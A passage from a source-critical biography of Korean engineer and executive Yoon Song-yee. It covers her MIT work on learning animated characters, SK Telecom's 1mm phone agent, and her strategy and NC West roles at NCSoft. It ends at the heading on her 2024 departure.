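# The career of Yoon Song-yee, from KAIST and MIT to NCSoft and after

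## Studies at KAIST and doctoral research at MIT, to 2000

Yoon Song-yee (윤송이), born on 26 December 1975, is a South Korean engineer, business executive and investor. She earned a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2000, worked as a consultant at McKinsey, and became a vice president of SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator, while still in her twenties. In 2008 she joined the online game company NCSoft as chief strategy officer, responsible for long-term plans, new businesses and major deals. She became president in 2015, with responsibility for the company's American arm, as Park (2015) reported in *Yoon Song-yee named NCsoft president*. She also chaired the nonprofit NC Cultural Foundation, and in 2024 she founded Principal Venture Partners, a venture capital firm for AI startups.

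Yoon is her family name, but sources vary in how they order and spell her full name. South Korea's English-language newspapers mostly write "Yoon Song-yee", while The Wall Street Journal's *In Line to Lead* (2004), a ranking of women in business, has "Yoon Song Yee". Her research papers use "Song-Yee Yoon" and most of her later business biographies use "Songyee Yoon", so a search for only one of these two forms will miss much of her career. Both appear in a single entry in SDF's *Value Reshuffling Digital Convergence* (2004), the speaker list of a conference in Seoul.

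### School and university in South Korea

Yoon attended Seoul Science High School, a school for gifted students, and then the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), a state-founded research university in Daejeon and one of South Korea's most selective. She earned a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering there at 21, according to The Wall Street Journal, and graduated with top honors, according to The Korea Times' *IT Prodigy Tenders Resignation* (2007).

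Two later biographies add that she helped to start a robot soccer tournament, in which teams of small wheeled robots play under computer control. *Songyee Yoon, Chief Strategy Officer and President of NCSOFT (active 2021-4)*, a page from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, lists her among the founding members of the "FIRA Micro Robot Soccer Competition" (FIRA is the international robot soccer federation). MEFest's speaker biography, *Dr. Songyee Yoon*, calls it the "Micro Robot World Cup Soccer Tournament". The tournament began at KAIST in the mid-1990s, so the claim fits what else is known of her. However, the two pages may not be independent sources, because MIT's is adapted from a biography on another institute's website and speaker biographies are often based on one another. Neither page describes what she did, and "founding member" could mean anything from organizing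 the event to playing on one of the first teams.

### A thesis about animals and animation

At MIT, Yoon enrolled in the Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences but did her research at the Media Laboratory, in Bruce Blumberg's Synthetic Characters group. A synthetic character is an animated creature run by software that chooses its own actions and responds to people in real time. The group wanted to build characters with the everyday common sense, ability to learn and empathy of animals such as dogs, according to the MIT Media Lab page on its work. Dogs are a sensible target because people readily credit them with feelings and intentions even though they can't hold a conversation, which no software of the late 1990s could do convincingly.

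Yoon's advisers were Gerald Schneider, a neuroscientist in her own department, and Blumberg. Her thesis, *Affective synthetic characters* (Yoon, 2000), had two corresponding aims. The first was to understand animal behavior, particularly what motivation and affect (emotion and mood) do for an animal, by expressing a theory of them as working software. The second was to build believable characters that people would find sympathetic.

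These aims differ more than they first appear to. A theory of dogs has to be right about dogs, whereas a cartoon dog only has to convince the viewer, and animators have managed that for a century with characters that have no internal workings. The aims converge when the character is interactive. An animator can draw a reaction to a scripted event, but can't draw one in advance for whatever a visitor might do next. The software has to generate that reaction on the spot, as real animals constantly do.

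### The creature kernel

Yoon's characters run on a design called the creature kernel, which has four parts. The perception system registers what is happening around the creature, including what people do. The motivation system covers the creature's needs and feelings. The behavior system selects an action, and the motor system animates it on the screen.

Three of these are what anyone would expect in a program that has to sense, decide and move. Yoon emphasized motivation, which she saw as the part that integrates the others and lets the creature exist as a functional whole. For example, a virtual dog sees the same bone whether it is hungry, full or frightened, and it can walk toward the bone or away from it. Perception and movement alone don't determine which it does. Hunger makes the bone worth noticing and leads the dog to walk toward it. If the animation also depends on the dog's state,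 a hungry dog can trot where a nervous one creeps, and a person watching can guess what the dog wants.

Yoon complained that designers of intelligent machines had often neglected motivation because they thought of it as the opposite of rationality. A chess program can play very well without a motivation system because it has one fixed goal, which a programmer can write in. But an animal has several needs that rise and fall through the day and often conflict, so it may have to choose between eating and running away. Any creature with more than one purpose needs a way to make such choices, whether that is called a motivation system or a changing table of priorities.

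Robert Burke, a master's student who joined the group in 1999 and called Yoon "my first sensei" in his acknowledgements, later described a design that makes the kernel's details easier to picture. In *It's about Time* (Burke 2001), a set of drives represents the creature's internal needs, and separate variables hold its emotional state. The creature satisfies a drive by performing an action or consuming something. At each moment it has to choose between exploiting what it already knows, exploring for something better, and reacting to what has just happened. This architecture is Burke's, not Yoon's, but internal needs are a concern in both.

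Yoon described the kernel's model as largely based on Blumberg's approach, though later profiles tend to credit the animated creatures to her alone. Blumberg (1996), a doctoral thesis that drew on classical animation and on ethology, the study of animal behavior, had already set out much of the problem. Such a creature must attend to what is relevant, act coherently toward its goals, let an observer see what it wants, learn from experience, and accept outside direction without losing its own character. The kernel was also a shared framework that the group used for its projects. Yoon's contribution seems to lie in the central role she gave to motivation, and in the learning she built on top of it.

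### Sydney K9.0, the virtual dog

The clearest demonstration of that learning was Sydney K9.0, a virtual dog that people could teach tricks. It shared its name with Blumberg's real dog, whom Resner, another student in the group, thanked in the acknowledgements to a master's thesis. Resner also credited Gary Wilkes there with introducing the group to clicker training, a method that dog trainers use and that Sydney was built to learn from.

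A person training Sydney, an animated dog, could use voice commands, a clicker (a small box that makes a short, sharp sound), a box of Milk-Bone dog biscuits and a training stick. A software module called DogEar picked up sounds from the room and passed them to the dog's perception system, so the trainer could speak to Sydney much as they would to a live dog.

Clicker training begins with classical conditioning, the kind of learning that Pavlov made famous. At first the click means nothing to the dog. The trainer repeatedly clicks and then gives a biscuit, whatever the dog is doing. After enough repetitions, the dog responds to the click as a sign that food is coming.

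The textbook account of this stage is the Rescorla-Wagner model. Let V be the strength of the link between click and food, λ the most it can reach, and k a learning rate between 0 and 1. With the click as the only signal, each pairing changes V by

k × (λ − V).

With λ at 1 and k at 0.3, the link rises from 0 to 0.3 after one pairing, 0.51 after two, and about 0.66 after three. The dog learns most when the biscuit is a surprise and hardly at all once the click predicts it fully.

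To teach the dog to sit, the trainer then waits for it to sit, or coaxes it into position with the stick, clicks the moment its haunches touch the ground, and gives it a biscuit. The dog becomes more likely to sit again. This is operant conditioning, in which the consequences of an act change how often the animal performs it. The trainer can go on to say "sit" just before the act and reward only the sits that follow the word, until the dog sits on the word alone. For harder tricks, the trainer shapes the behavior by clicking for rough attempts at first and only for better ones later.

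The click marks the act as it happens, whereas a biscuit takes a second or two to arrive. By then the dog has stood up and turned toward the hand, so a biscuit without a click rewards standing up and turning. The dog has already learned that the click means food is coming, so it can wait for the biscuit.

The training involves every part of the kernel. The perception system has to recognize the click and the command. The motivation system has to make the dog want food, or the biscuit would not be a reward. The behavior system has to make the rewarded act more likely, and the motor system has to perform it. The central argument of *Interactive Training for Synthetic Characters* (Yoon, Burke and colleagues, 2000) is that a convincing character must learn from its own past, but that a designer who adds a standard learning algorithm without regard for the character's motivations and desires will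 break the illusion of life. That seems right, since a dog that learned every command at once, whether or not it wanted biscuits, would seem like a machine.

The same paper gave another reason for wanting characters that learn, which is that each one can adapt to its own user. Yoon later brought this idea to the phone character 1mm at SK Telecom. The paper appeared in the proceedings of the AAAI conference, one of the main conferences in artificial intelligence. A companion paper, *Motivation driven learning for interactive synthetic characters* (Yoon, Blumberg and Schneider, 2000), appeared the same year at a conference on autonomous agents. Yoon was first author of both.

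Sydney met Yoon's engineering needs. It learned from ordinary training equipment, and Yoon could explain both kinds of conditioning by pointing to what each part of the kernel was doing. It is weaker as a theory of real dogs, because quite different mechanisms can produce the same tricks, so successful training does not show which mechanism is closer to a dog's. Burke's thesis describes one such alternative. Burke objected that models in the Rescorla-Wagner tradition, which represent only the strength of associations, have serious trouble explaining how an animal learns *when* to expect a reward. Burke therefore gave a virtual creature explicit representations of time and rate, and clicker training worked on that creature too.

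### The dancers of (void*)

The thesis tested the kernel a second time on a more comic project, *(void\*): A Cast of Characters*, an installation that the group took to the 1999 meeting of SIGGRAPH, the main computer graphics conference. Its title borrows notation from the programming language C. MIT Media Lab's *(void \*)* (1999) described the installation as a virtual lounge where, as in a nightclub, body language and group dynamics matter a good deal and talk matters little. The setting was a good choice because the characters could not talk.

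Three of the characters, Earl, Elliot and Eddie, had distinct personalities. A visitor could "possess" one by holding a pair of forks stuck into bread buns, like the ones Charlie Chaplin makes dance in *The Gold Rush*. The visitor controlled the character's dance by wiggling the forks in various ways.

Possession is hard to design because a character loses its personality if the visitor has complete control, but the visitor has nothing to do if the character ignores the forks. Blumberg's 1996 thesis had listed outside control among the problems for creatures of this kind, and (void*) made it the main focus. Earl was supposed to keep the same personality under a visitor's control. In her account, Yoon stresses that the characters learned and changed their attitude during the interaction, and that their different personalities affected how it went.

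Yoon surveyed novice users about how well the characters' personalities were represented. Novices were better suited to this than the designers, who knew what each character was meant to be like and would have seen it whether it was there or not. The survey could test only the practical half of the thesis, because visitors could report that Eddie seemed different from Elliot but couldn't tell whether the software behind the difference resembled anything in an animal.

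The installation was a group production. It built on an earlier piece, *Swamped!*, shown at SIGGRAPH the year before, and combined the characters with an automatic camera system and music that the software composed as events unfolded. Blumberg presented it to the conference in *(void\*)* (1999), and SIGGRAPH's *Song-Yee Yoon* lists her as a contributor from the Synthetic Characters group. The group was no longer active by 2004.

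### The name of the degree and the "youngest" claim

Accounts of Yoon's career differ on the field of the doctorate. Some give artificial intelligence. Others give computational neuroscience, including MIT's department page and SDF's *Renaissance Now* (2010), another speaker list from the Seoul conference. The MIT catalogue entry for Yoon's thesis records a Ph.D. from the Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences. Its only subject heading is the department's name, and it mentions neither field.

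Artificial intelligence is a better informal label for the work than computational neuroscience. Yoon designed software that perceives, chooses and learns, and published on it at an AI conference. Computational neuroscience usually means mathematical models of neurons and brain circuits, while the creature kernel models an animal much more coarsely, through its needs, choices and actions. The neuroscience label has some basis, given the department and a neuroscientist as co-adviser, and a theory of motivation in software is at least a computational theory about animals. But the label seems to have been added later. The same conference's 2004 biography mentioned no field and described only animated creatures, written in Java, that changed as people interacted with them. By 2010 this had become a doctorate in computational neuroscience based on "adaptive and intelligent system design".

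The other common claim is that Yoon was the youngest Korean to earn such a degree. Her age is well supported. The Wall Street Journal put the doctorate three years after her KAIST degree, which makes her 24, and with a birthday on 26 December she was 24 for almost all of 2000. The claim that she was the youngest goes back to a December 2007 article in The Korea Times, which called her "the youngest Korean woman to obtain such a degree". Later accounts dropped the word "woman", which extended the claim to all Koreans. The original wording is also vague, since "such a degree" could mean a doctorate from MIT or from anywhere, and the newspaper offered no list or earlier holder to compare her with. The narrower claim may well be true, but its only source is one sentence in a news story about her resignation from SK Telecom, and the broader claim has no support.

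According to Korean press accounts, Yoon inspired the character of the brilliant engineering student whom Lee Na-young plays in the television drama *KAIST*.

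## Consulting at McKinsey and an executive post at SK Telecom, 2000 to 2007

Yoon left research after her doctorate. She worked at McKinsey, the management consulting firm, and at WiderThan.com, a mobile phone software developer, before SK Telecom hired her. The order of the two jobs is uncertain, because The Korea Times mentions both without dates and the speaker biographies from her SK Telecom years omit WiderThan.com. She must have held both within about four years, since she finished at MIT in 2000 and by 6 May 2004 the Seoul Digital Forum listed her among its speakers as a vice president of SK Telecom.

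At McKinsey, Yoon was an engagement manager, the consultant who runs a client's project day to day. Engagement managers divide the client's problem among a small team, check the analysis and deal with the client, while the firm's partners win the work and answer for it. Yoon advised technology, media and entertainment companies in Asia, the United States and Europe on strategy, mergers and acquisitions, and improving their operations. She also belonged to the firm's Asia-Pacific leadership group for those industries. New consultants usually need a couple of years to reach her rank, so she probably spent most of the four years at McKinsey.

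### A vice president at 28

SK Telecom made Yoon its vice president for communication intelligence in 2004. The title referred to a business in personalized phone services built on agents, which are programs that act for a user with some independence, for example by suggesting a film before the user looks for one. By 2006 her job had grown. *Being Intelligent* (2006), a Seoul Digital Forum speaker list, lists her as leading the company's user interface strategy and the development of a platform for context-aware services, which adjust to the user's situation.

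Yoon was 28 at the appointment, as The Korea Times reports, though press accounts often say 29. She turned 28 on 26 December 2003 and already held the post in early May 2004. The figure of 29 comes from subtracting her birth year from 2004, a method that some South Korean laws also use. The Korea Times seems to have used the same method elsewhere in its article, which calls her 32 two days before her 32nd birthday. Traditional Korean age counting, which makes a child one at birth and adds a year every New Year's Day, would have made her 30 throughout 2004.

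Most accounts call her SK Telecom's first female executive and its youngest, but The Korea Times called her the youngest executive in the business community. SK Telecom could have checked the narrower claim against its own records, though the broader one is much harder to establish, particularly because the families that control big companies in South Korea often promote their children early.

### A character on the phone

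By 2005 SK Telecom had little room left to grow by signing up new customers. About 39 million people, 78% of the population, had a mobile subscription, and 19 million of them were with SK Telecom. The growth was in data. *2005 모바일 이슈 총정리* (임, 2005), a trade magazine's review of the year in mobile phones, reports that mobile internet revenue at the three Korean operators rose from 548 billion won in 2001 to 2.7 trillion won in 2004, or from 4.6% to 16.5% of their sales. But to reach anything on the mobile internet, users had to work through menus on a tiny screen with a number pad. Yoon's solution was a character that would fetch what they wanted.

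The service, 1mm, went on sale in April 2005. The name meant that only a millimeter separated users from their mobile services. The Mobile Internet's *SK Telecom offers new cell phone Internet service* (2005) reported the launch of what appears to be the same service, though without naming it, and quoted Yoon on customers who "want to quickly and accurately find needed information".

*The study on the current status of the intelligent agent* (Maeng and Park, 2006), a paper from Chung-Ang University in Seoul, gives the fullest account of how 1mm worked and calls it the first agent-based service sold on Korean mobile phones. Users chose a character, told it about themselves and exchanged typed messages with it, and they could still use the phone's basic functions while doing so. At launch the character could provide about ten kinds of information, including news, weather, television listings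 and films, and it also recommended restaurants.

One of the more specialized modules recommended music from MelOn, SK Telecom's music service, and passed on friends' recommendations. Another tracked the user's loyalty points across different schemes and could convert one kind into another. A third showed the user's phone usage records, and a fourth suggested outside content based on the user's tastes and habits.

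In Maeng and Park's view, those habits made 1mm different from other personalized services of the time, which relied on what customers had entered about themselves and their interests. 1mm also drew on what customers did, such as their calling patterns, so its profile of a user became more complete the more that person used it. It combined this profile with the conversation to build a reply from material its makers had defined in advance.

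1mm adapted to its user, an idea from Yoon's doctoral work, but it doesn't seem to have included the creature kernel's motivation system. Maeng and Park describe a character that keeps a profile and answers messages but has no needs of its own. Perhaps a 2005 phone lacked the capacity for such a system. Users who wanted a weather forecast also might not have tolerated a character whose mood could keep it from answering.

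The 1mm service cost 1,200 won a month, a little over a US dollar, plus network charges and paid content. The phone was a bigger expense, because the service ran only on new handsets. Three were available at launch, made by LG and Samsung.

### Too early, or the wrong idea?

The Korea Times later wrote that Yoon had failed with 1mm, but gave no figures. SK Telecom's announcements, 임's review and the academic papers on the service don't give user numbers either, so how badly it did can be judged only from indirect evidence.

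SK Telecom's MelOn, which opened five months before 1mm, grew from 690,000 members in January 2005 to 3.2 million in September, by 임's figures. Koreans were clearly willing to take up a new data service they liked. But MelOn also worked on computers and MP3 players, as Kim (2005) noted in slides on the company's services, so nobody had to replace a phone to join. 1mm required a special handset, and other products that did had a much worse year than MelOn. Samsung's two phones for 3D games sold about 60,000 units between them, and the studios that had made expensive games for such phones had almost no customers.

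The company evidently knew about the obstacle. In July 2005 SK Telecom opened a website where anyone could try 1mm free on a picture of a compatible handset. It said the site was for customers whose phones didn't support its services or who couldn't afford them. In August, at the opening of a showcase of new technology at Incheon airport, SK Telecom announced that it had included 1mm alongside satellite television and 3D games.

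By December 임 openly doubted 1mm, asking whether it had run too far ahead on its own, whether the market was still immature, or whether the service had nothing to do with what the market needed. 임 hoped it would not turn out to be just a way to claim the concept and test the features. If 1mm was merely early, SK Telecom could wait for cheaper data and better phones, but waiting would not help if customers didn't want a character to give them the weather.

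Maeng and Park, writing a few months later, leaned toward "early". People avoided the mobile internet because they couldn't tell what a session would cost, so Maeng and Park proposed a small on-screen window showing the running total. They also suggested letting users buy clothes for their characters, as users already did for their figures on the social network Cyworld. But they had doubts about the product. Users expected an agent to do everything, an agent with a handful of functions could hardly cope with the range of human feeling, and developers and users were not always interested in the same things.

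### What users made of the character

Another study, probably from early 2006, looked at the conversations themselves. *Empirical Study on User Behavior in Character Intelligent Agent on Mobile Environment*, by Choi, Jo and Park, doesn't name the service, but the service is almost certainly 1mm, because the paper describes a phone character released in early 2005 and cites a news report on SK Telecom's launch.

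The three researchers, from Seoul Women's University, interviewed 11 users aged 15 to 24, one at a time, for about two hours each. In the first part, they watched each person use the character and wrote down the whole conversation. In the second, they asked about the service in general. They then split the transcripts into the smallest meaningful units and sorted these into groups. The researchers had picked participants to cover different levels of use. Five were heavy users, two were moderate users, and four had given up after a month, so the last figure can't be read as a dropout rate.

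Users turned out to see the character in one of four ways: as a person, a pet, a machine or a toy. The sharpest contrast was between those who saw a person and those who saw a machine. The first group treated the character considerately, and among the feelings they described were fondness and relief from loneliness. Some called it a friend, though the word "fake" came up too. The second group swore at it. They enjoyed its novelty, but they were also irritated, and some had resigned themselves to never getting what they asked for. The counts that Choi and colleagues took from the transcripts give an idea of why:

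| | Users who saw a person | Users who saw a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Character's answer did not fit the conversation | 4 | 12 |
| Character repeated itself | 2 | 13 |
| User broke off the conversation | 5 | 17 |

Choi and colleagues concluded that people receive the same kind of response differently depending on what they take the character to be. From the table, it seems at least as likely that people come to see a character as a machine because it repeats itself and misses the point. The study can't settle which came first. The researchers acknowledged that they had few participants, no statistics and no way to establish cause. They did not report how many of the 11 fell into each group, so the raw counts are not strictly comparable.

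Yoon had mixed success with her original aim of creating sympathetic characters. Some teenagers and students warmed to a figure on a phone screen. But unlike Sydney and the nightclub characters of *(void\*)*, 1mm had to hold conversations, using the language software of 2005, and these broke the illusion.

### From 1mm to T-Interactive

After 1mm, Yoon took charge of developing T-Interactive, a service for the idle screen, which a phone shows when nobody is using it. T-Interactive seems to have been a continuation of 1mm. *A study for users' core needs on the idle screen*, by Kang, Kim and colleagues, reports a survey of 300 people conducted by a team from SK Telecom and a partner company in August and September 2007. It lists 100 of them as users of "1mm(TI)", where TI stands for T-Interactive. 1mm therefore still had users more than two years after its launch, so "failed" is a little too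 final, even if it never became popular.

The same study is the best evidence on 임's third question. Besides the survey, the team photographed people's desks, belongings and phone screens, and had groups of users lay out an ideal idle screen from a kit of parts. Participants asked for detailed settings and plenty of information, but then, in a first round, left the parts they were given unchanged. They mostly put a clock, the weather, a calendar, memos, news and mail on the screen. They said they would rather have nothing if any of it cost money or slowed the phone down.

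Kang and colleagues blamed the poor uptake of idle-screen services partly on high phone bills and fears about performance, but more on operators that designed one uniform service from their own point of view and ignored the user's circumstances. The criticism applied to the whole industry, but it is awkward for 1mm, which had been marketed as knowing its user. The findings went into the second version of T-Interactive, which let users personalize the screen themselves by arranging small tools called widgets, whereas 1mm had left much of the personalizing to its character.

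### Advisory seats and honors

Yoon gained most of her public standing before 1mm, so it did not depend on how 1mm sold. SDF's biography of May 2004 lists her as a member of the Presidential Advisory Council on Science and Technology and of the science ministry's committee for innovative technology. It also lists two planning bodies in Seoul, one for a science museum and one for Digital Media City, a district the city was developing for media and technology companies. It gives no terms of office and does not describe her work on any of these bodies. She also taught digital media and entertainment, as a lecturer at Seoul National, Yonsei and Sogang universities by 2004 and, according to the 2006 biography, as an adjunct professor at Yonsei and Ewha.

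In November 2004, The Wall Street Journal put her on its list of 50 women to watch in business. The Korea Times also gives the year as 2004, though Seoul Digital Forum gives it as 2005. The World Economic Forum named her a New Asian Leader in 2004 and a Young Global Leader, an honor for people under 40, in 2006. Both 2004 honors came before 1mm went on sale, so they recognized her promise and her position more than anything SK Telecom's customers had seen.

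### Resignation

Yoon offered SK Telecom her resignation in December 2007. The Korea Times reported on 24 December that the company had not yet accepted it. Company officials told the newspaper that she had submitted it the previous week, just before an executive reshuffle, and that she wanted a break from work. Nobody quoted in the article said she resigned because she expected to lose standing in the reshuffle, though the timing and the article's remark about 1mm make that a natural guess. She joined NCSoft in 2008 after a short break.

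## Strategy chief and president at NCSoft and head of NC West, 2008 to 2024

When Yoon joined NCSoft in 2008, the company made online role-playing games in which thousands of players share one world. Two of them, the medieval fantasies *Lineage* and *Lineage II*, brought in 76% of sales in the last quarter of 2007, according to figures in GamesIndustry.biz's *NCsoft announces fiscal year 2007 results*. *Guild Wars*, from the company's American studio ArenaNet, was third with 11%.

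NCSoft's sales rose 5% in 2008 to 346.6 billion won, about $249 million, but its net profit fell 40% to 27.2 billion won. In its earnings statement, which the games website Ten Ton Hammer published, the company blamed the late launch of a new game, *Aion*, and higher marketing costs.

Yoon started as a vice president, and by May 2010 SDF listed her as senior executive vice president and chief strategy officer. She was an executive at SK Telecom from 2004 until the end of 2007, so she can't have changed jobs in 2004, the year that Lee Hyo-won's June 2008 article in The Korea Times gives for her "transfer" to NCSoft. Lee may have meant a part-time role, such as an outside seat on NCSoft's board.

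### The founder's family

Yoon married Kim Taek-jin, NCSoft's founder and chief executive, before she joined the company. Kim's younger brother, Kim Taek-heon, was chief publishing officer and ran several of the overseas offices. The Korea Times (2024) described NCSoft as traditionally a family-run business, with the Kim family in key positions.

The usual worry about family-run companies is that relatives can keep jobs an outsider would lose, at the other shareholders' expense. This applies more to NCSoft than to a private family firm, because NCSoft is publicly traded and Kim Taek-jin owns only about 12% of its shares. When both relatives gave up their posts in 2024, NCSoft said the changes were for growth and focus and didn't mention the family.

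Yoon had already been a vice president of a much larger company, so her hiring is easy to explain without her marriage to NCSoft's chief executive. But the marriage makes her later promotions weaker evidence of how well she did the job.

### What she was responsible for

A speaker biography from VentureBeat lists Yoon's responsibilities as early monetization (how a game makes money from its players), organization, marketing, branding, partnerships and licensing. She also led NC University, the company's training arm. The Asia Business Daily's *Yoon Song-i, Former NCSoft President, Steps Down as Chairperson* (2025) reports that she led NCSoft's investments in other companies and was known for her interest in startups. By June 2021 she also chaired the environmental, social and governance committee, according to The Asia Business Daily's *NC Leading ESG Management in the Gaming Industry, Focusing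 on 'AI Ethics'*.

Much of this work leaves no public trace, so it's easier to judge her by the projects that people credit to her by name.

The best-known launch credited to Yoon is the Western release of *Guild Wars 2*. In January 2015 Park reported that "market insiders" credited her with contributing to successful launches in the United States and Europe, including one of "Guild War". They must have meant the sequel, which came out in 2012, because *Bellevue Online-Game Company ArenaNet Terminating 143 jobs* (Conroy, 2019) gives April 2005 as the release date of the first *Guild Wars*, before Yoon joined NCSoft. The sequel was also under way before she arrived. NCSoft had at one stage planned to release it in late 2008, then delayed it to 2010 or 2011, as MCV's *NCsoft profits fall in 2008* reported.

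ArenaNet designed and built the game, but a strategy chief could have influenced its budget, timing, marketing and price. The insiders were anonymous and spoke at the time of her promotion, and Park's article doesn't explain what she did. She probably helped, but it isn't known how much.

There is weaker evidence that Yoon led the deal that brought *Blade & Soul*, a martial-arts game, to China through the internet company Tencent. MMO Culture, a games blog, credited her with it in a short post about her promotion, but gave no source. Much of the post follows Park's article almost word for word, and the sentence about Tencent is one of the few additions. The claim is plausible because licensing and partnerships were part of her job, but a contract of that size would also have needed the chief executive and the team that made the game.

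### The AI research group

NCSoft began its AI research with a task force in February 2011 (Jun, 2019). NCSoft's *Introducing NC's Technology Blog, 'NC Research'* (2023) describes this as the first AI center at a South Korean game company. By March 2018 the task force had become two centers, one for AI in general and one for natural language processing (software that handles human language), with about 100 engineers in total. By 2023 NCSoft had 300 people working on AI, according to The Asia Business Daily's *For More Fun Games, 300 People Deployed for AI Research*.

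MIT EECS's *School of Engineering welcomes Songyee Yoon PhD ’00 as visiting innovation scholar* describes Yoon's role in founding the AI Center as "pivotal". An older MIT EECS page calls her instrumental in founding both centers and in establishing NCSoft itself. The claim about NCSoft is wrong, because Kim founded the company in March 1997, when Yoon was a 21-year-old student. That error makes the page's claim about the centers harder to trust.

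NCSoft's own publicity credited Kim. According to a 2018 report in Aju Business Daily, Kim had named AI as a new growth engine in 2011, and both centers answered directly to him. Both accounts could be true, since a chief executive can approve what a strategy chief has proposed.

There are also hints of Yoon's influence in the group's work. Jang Jung-seon, a director of the language center, said in 2018 that one goal was to build an "AI friend" that could give users the information they were most interested in. That description also fits 1mm, the phone character Yoon had launched at SK Telecom 13 years earlier. In a *Lineage* event called Mirror War, players fought computer-controlled enemies that learned by trial and error, dropped strategies that failed and cooperated with one another. Sydney K9.0, Yoon's virtual dog at MIT, was also built to learn from consequences. Still, by then many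 engineers who had never heard of Yoon were working on assistants and on game characters that learn.

Others ran the research day to day. Lee Jae-hee, the chief research officer, oversaw both centers until early 2024. NCSoft then merged them into one research headquarters under Kim and put Lee Yeonsu, head of the language center, in charge, as The Asia Business Daily's *NC reorganizes AI research division* reported.

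In February 2025 NCSoft spun the group off as a subsidiary, NC AI, with Lee Yeonsu as chief executive. NC AI had about 200 staff, 160 of them researchers, and sold speech, dubbing and 3D modeling tools to game, media and fashion companies, according to The Asia Business Daily's *NC AI Research Team Started with Four Members*. That article dates the research from 2014, the year Lee joined, which may be when her own part in it began. Yoon had given up her last management post at NCSoft six months before the spin-off.

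### President and head of NC West

NCSoft announced Yoon's promotion to president in January 2015. She was one of five executives promoted in a reshuffle that the company said would strengthen its global business, innovation and product development. Her new duties were to plan the globalization strategy and manage NC West Holdings, the parent of its North American and European businesses.

She was therefore running NC West by early 2015, and by February 2019 the American press was calling her its chief executive. In July 2021 NCSoft hired Jeffrey Anderson, an American games executive, as chief executive of NCSoft West, yet Korean reports from 2024 still describe Yoon as chief executive of NC West Holdings. Most likely, Anderson took over the operating company and she kept the parent.

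The business she took on was already changing. NCSoft had closed one American studio, Paragon, in August 2012, along with its superhero game *City of Heroes*, though it isn't clear whether she had any say over NC West by then. In 2015 NCSoft handed the publishing of *Guild Wars 2* to ArenaNet. That November, NC West opened Iron Tiger Studios in San Mateo, California, to adapt Korean mobile games for Western players and make some of its own. In 2018 NC West closed Carbine Studios, which had made the online game *WildStar*.

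NCSoft's sales by region roughly show how the Western business did, but not whether it made money. The company results in the table come from The Asia Business Daily's *NC, Q4 Revenue Up 34% and Operating Profit Up 25%* for 2019, the same newspaper's *NC reports 372.5 billion KRW operating profit last year, down 55% YoY* for 2021, and NCSoft for 2023.

| | NCSoft's revenue (billion won) | Sales in North America and Europe (billion won) | Western share |
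|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,701 | 92.6 | 5.4% |
| 2021 | 2,309 | 114.3 | 5.0% |
| 2023 | 1,780 | 135.8 | 7.6% |

Western sales rose by almost half in four years. In dollars the rise was smaller, from roughly $79 million to $104 million, because the won weakened. The West was also a much smaller part of the company than when she joined. North America and Europe had brought in about 16% of sales in the last quarter of 2008. Their share shrank mainly because NCSoft put *Lineage* on phones and Korean players spent enormous sums on it. Mobile games brought in 1.6 trillion won in 2021, about 14 times the company's Western sales. This is a disappointing result for an executive whose brief was globalization, though no Western business was likely to keep pace with those games.

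### The ArenaNet layoffs

In February 2019 Yoon emailed staff in the West that cuts were coming. "Where we are is not sustainable," she wrote in the email, parts of which Kotaku Australia published. She gave three reasons: revenue from existing games was falling as the franchises aged, delays to new PC and mobile games had used up money, and operating costs in the West had risen.

ArenaNet then notified the state of Washington that it would lay off 143 people, starting on 1 March. The studio had employed a little over 400, according to GeekWire, so about a third of the staff lost their jobs. The Spokesman-Review reported that they would get several months of pay and benefits.

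ArenaNet's spokesman gave a more specific reason than Yoon had, saying the studio had canceled unannounced projects. The company also said the cuts were part of a larger reorganization in the West and would not affect the two *Guild Wars* games or their planned updates. PC Gamer's *ArenaNet lays off 'a number' of employees ahead of NCSoft West merger* described that reorganization as a merger of the studio with NCSoft West.

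These explanations are compatible. *Guild Wars 2* was more than six years old, and the canceled projects were presumably among those meant to replace its income. The complaint about costs is also believable. NCSoft sold only about $79 million worth of games in North America and Europe that year, and ArenaNet alone had been paying 400 people in the Seattle area, where programmers are expensive. The email, as published, doesn't address management's share of the blame. Yoon had been responsible for NC West for at least four years by then, and decisions about which projects to fund, and for how long, would normally go through the parent company.

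NCSoft laid off about 20% of its American employees in 2023, according to KED Global's *NCSOFT taps ex-Pearl Abyss US head to lead N.America unit*.

### From 350 employees to 5,000

According to a biography on the World Economic Forum's *Songyee Yoon* page, under Yoon's leadership NCSoft's workforce grew from 350 to 5,000 people in seven countries and its revenue passed $2 billion.

The revenue figure is only just accurate. NCSoft took in 2.31 trillion won in 2021, or about $2.02 billion at that year's average exchange rate. Revenue rose to 2.57 trillion won in 2022, according to The Asia Business Daily's *NCSoft Reports Operating Profit of 559 Billion KRW Last Year*, but the won had weakened, so the dollar figure fell slightly, to about $1.99 billion. In won, revenue in 2022 was more than seven times its 2008 level.

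The figure of 5,000 employees is plausible as a peak. An undated biography from MEFest gives more than 4,000. The company still has about 3,100 employees after job cuts, and Bizhankook's *After Laying Off Over 2,000 Employees* puts those cuts at over 2,000.

The starting figure of 350 is the doubtful one. If NCSoft had employed only 350 people in 2008, its revenue per employee would have been about a billion won, or $700,000, which is remarkably high for a company running several online games on three continents. Lee Hyo-won's article from that summer also credits NCSoft with the world's largest research and development team in online games. A staff of 350 would fit the company's first few years much better. The biography's starting figure seems to date from well before Yoon arrived, which makes the growth during her tenure look far greater than it was.

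NCSoft had also mostly expanded abroad before she joined. In 2008 it was already selling games in Japan, Taiwan, North America and Europe, and 44% of its sales in the last quarter of that year came from outside South Korea.

It is generous to say that NCSoft grew "under her leadership", since Yoon was its strategy chief. *Aion*, which NCSoft had developed before she joined and released in her first year, brought in 252 billion won in 2009, or 43% of game revenue, according to GameSpot's *NCsoft full-year results fly on Aion* (2010). In the 2010s, the mobile versions of *Lineage* became the main source of growth, and one of them, *Lineage M*, earned 546 billion won in 2021. Yoon may well have helped decide how these games charged players, since monetization was among her duties. But development teams in South Korea made the games, and Kim was chief executive throughout.

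A smaller achievement is easier to credit to Yoon, who personally oversaw the development of Laughing Peanut, a daycare center for employees' children at NCSoft's research and development center in Pangyo, south of Seoul. Her biographies list its capacity as 400 places, but other accounts list 200. The center may have expanded, or one of the figures may be wrong.

### Leaving in 2024

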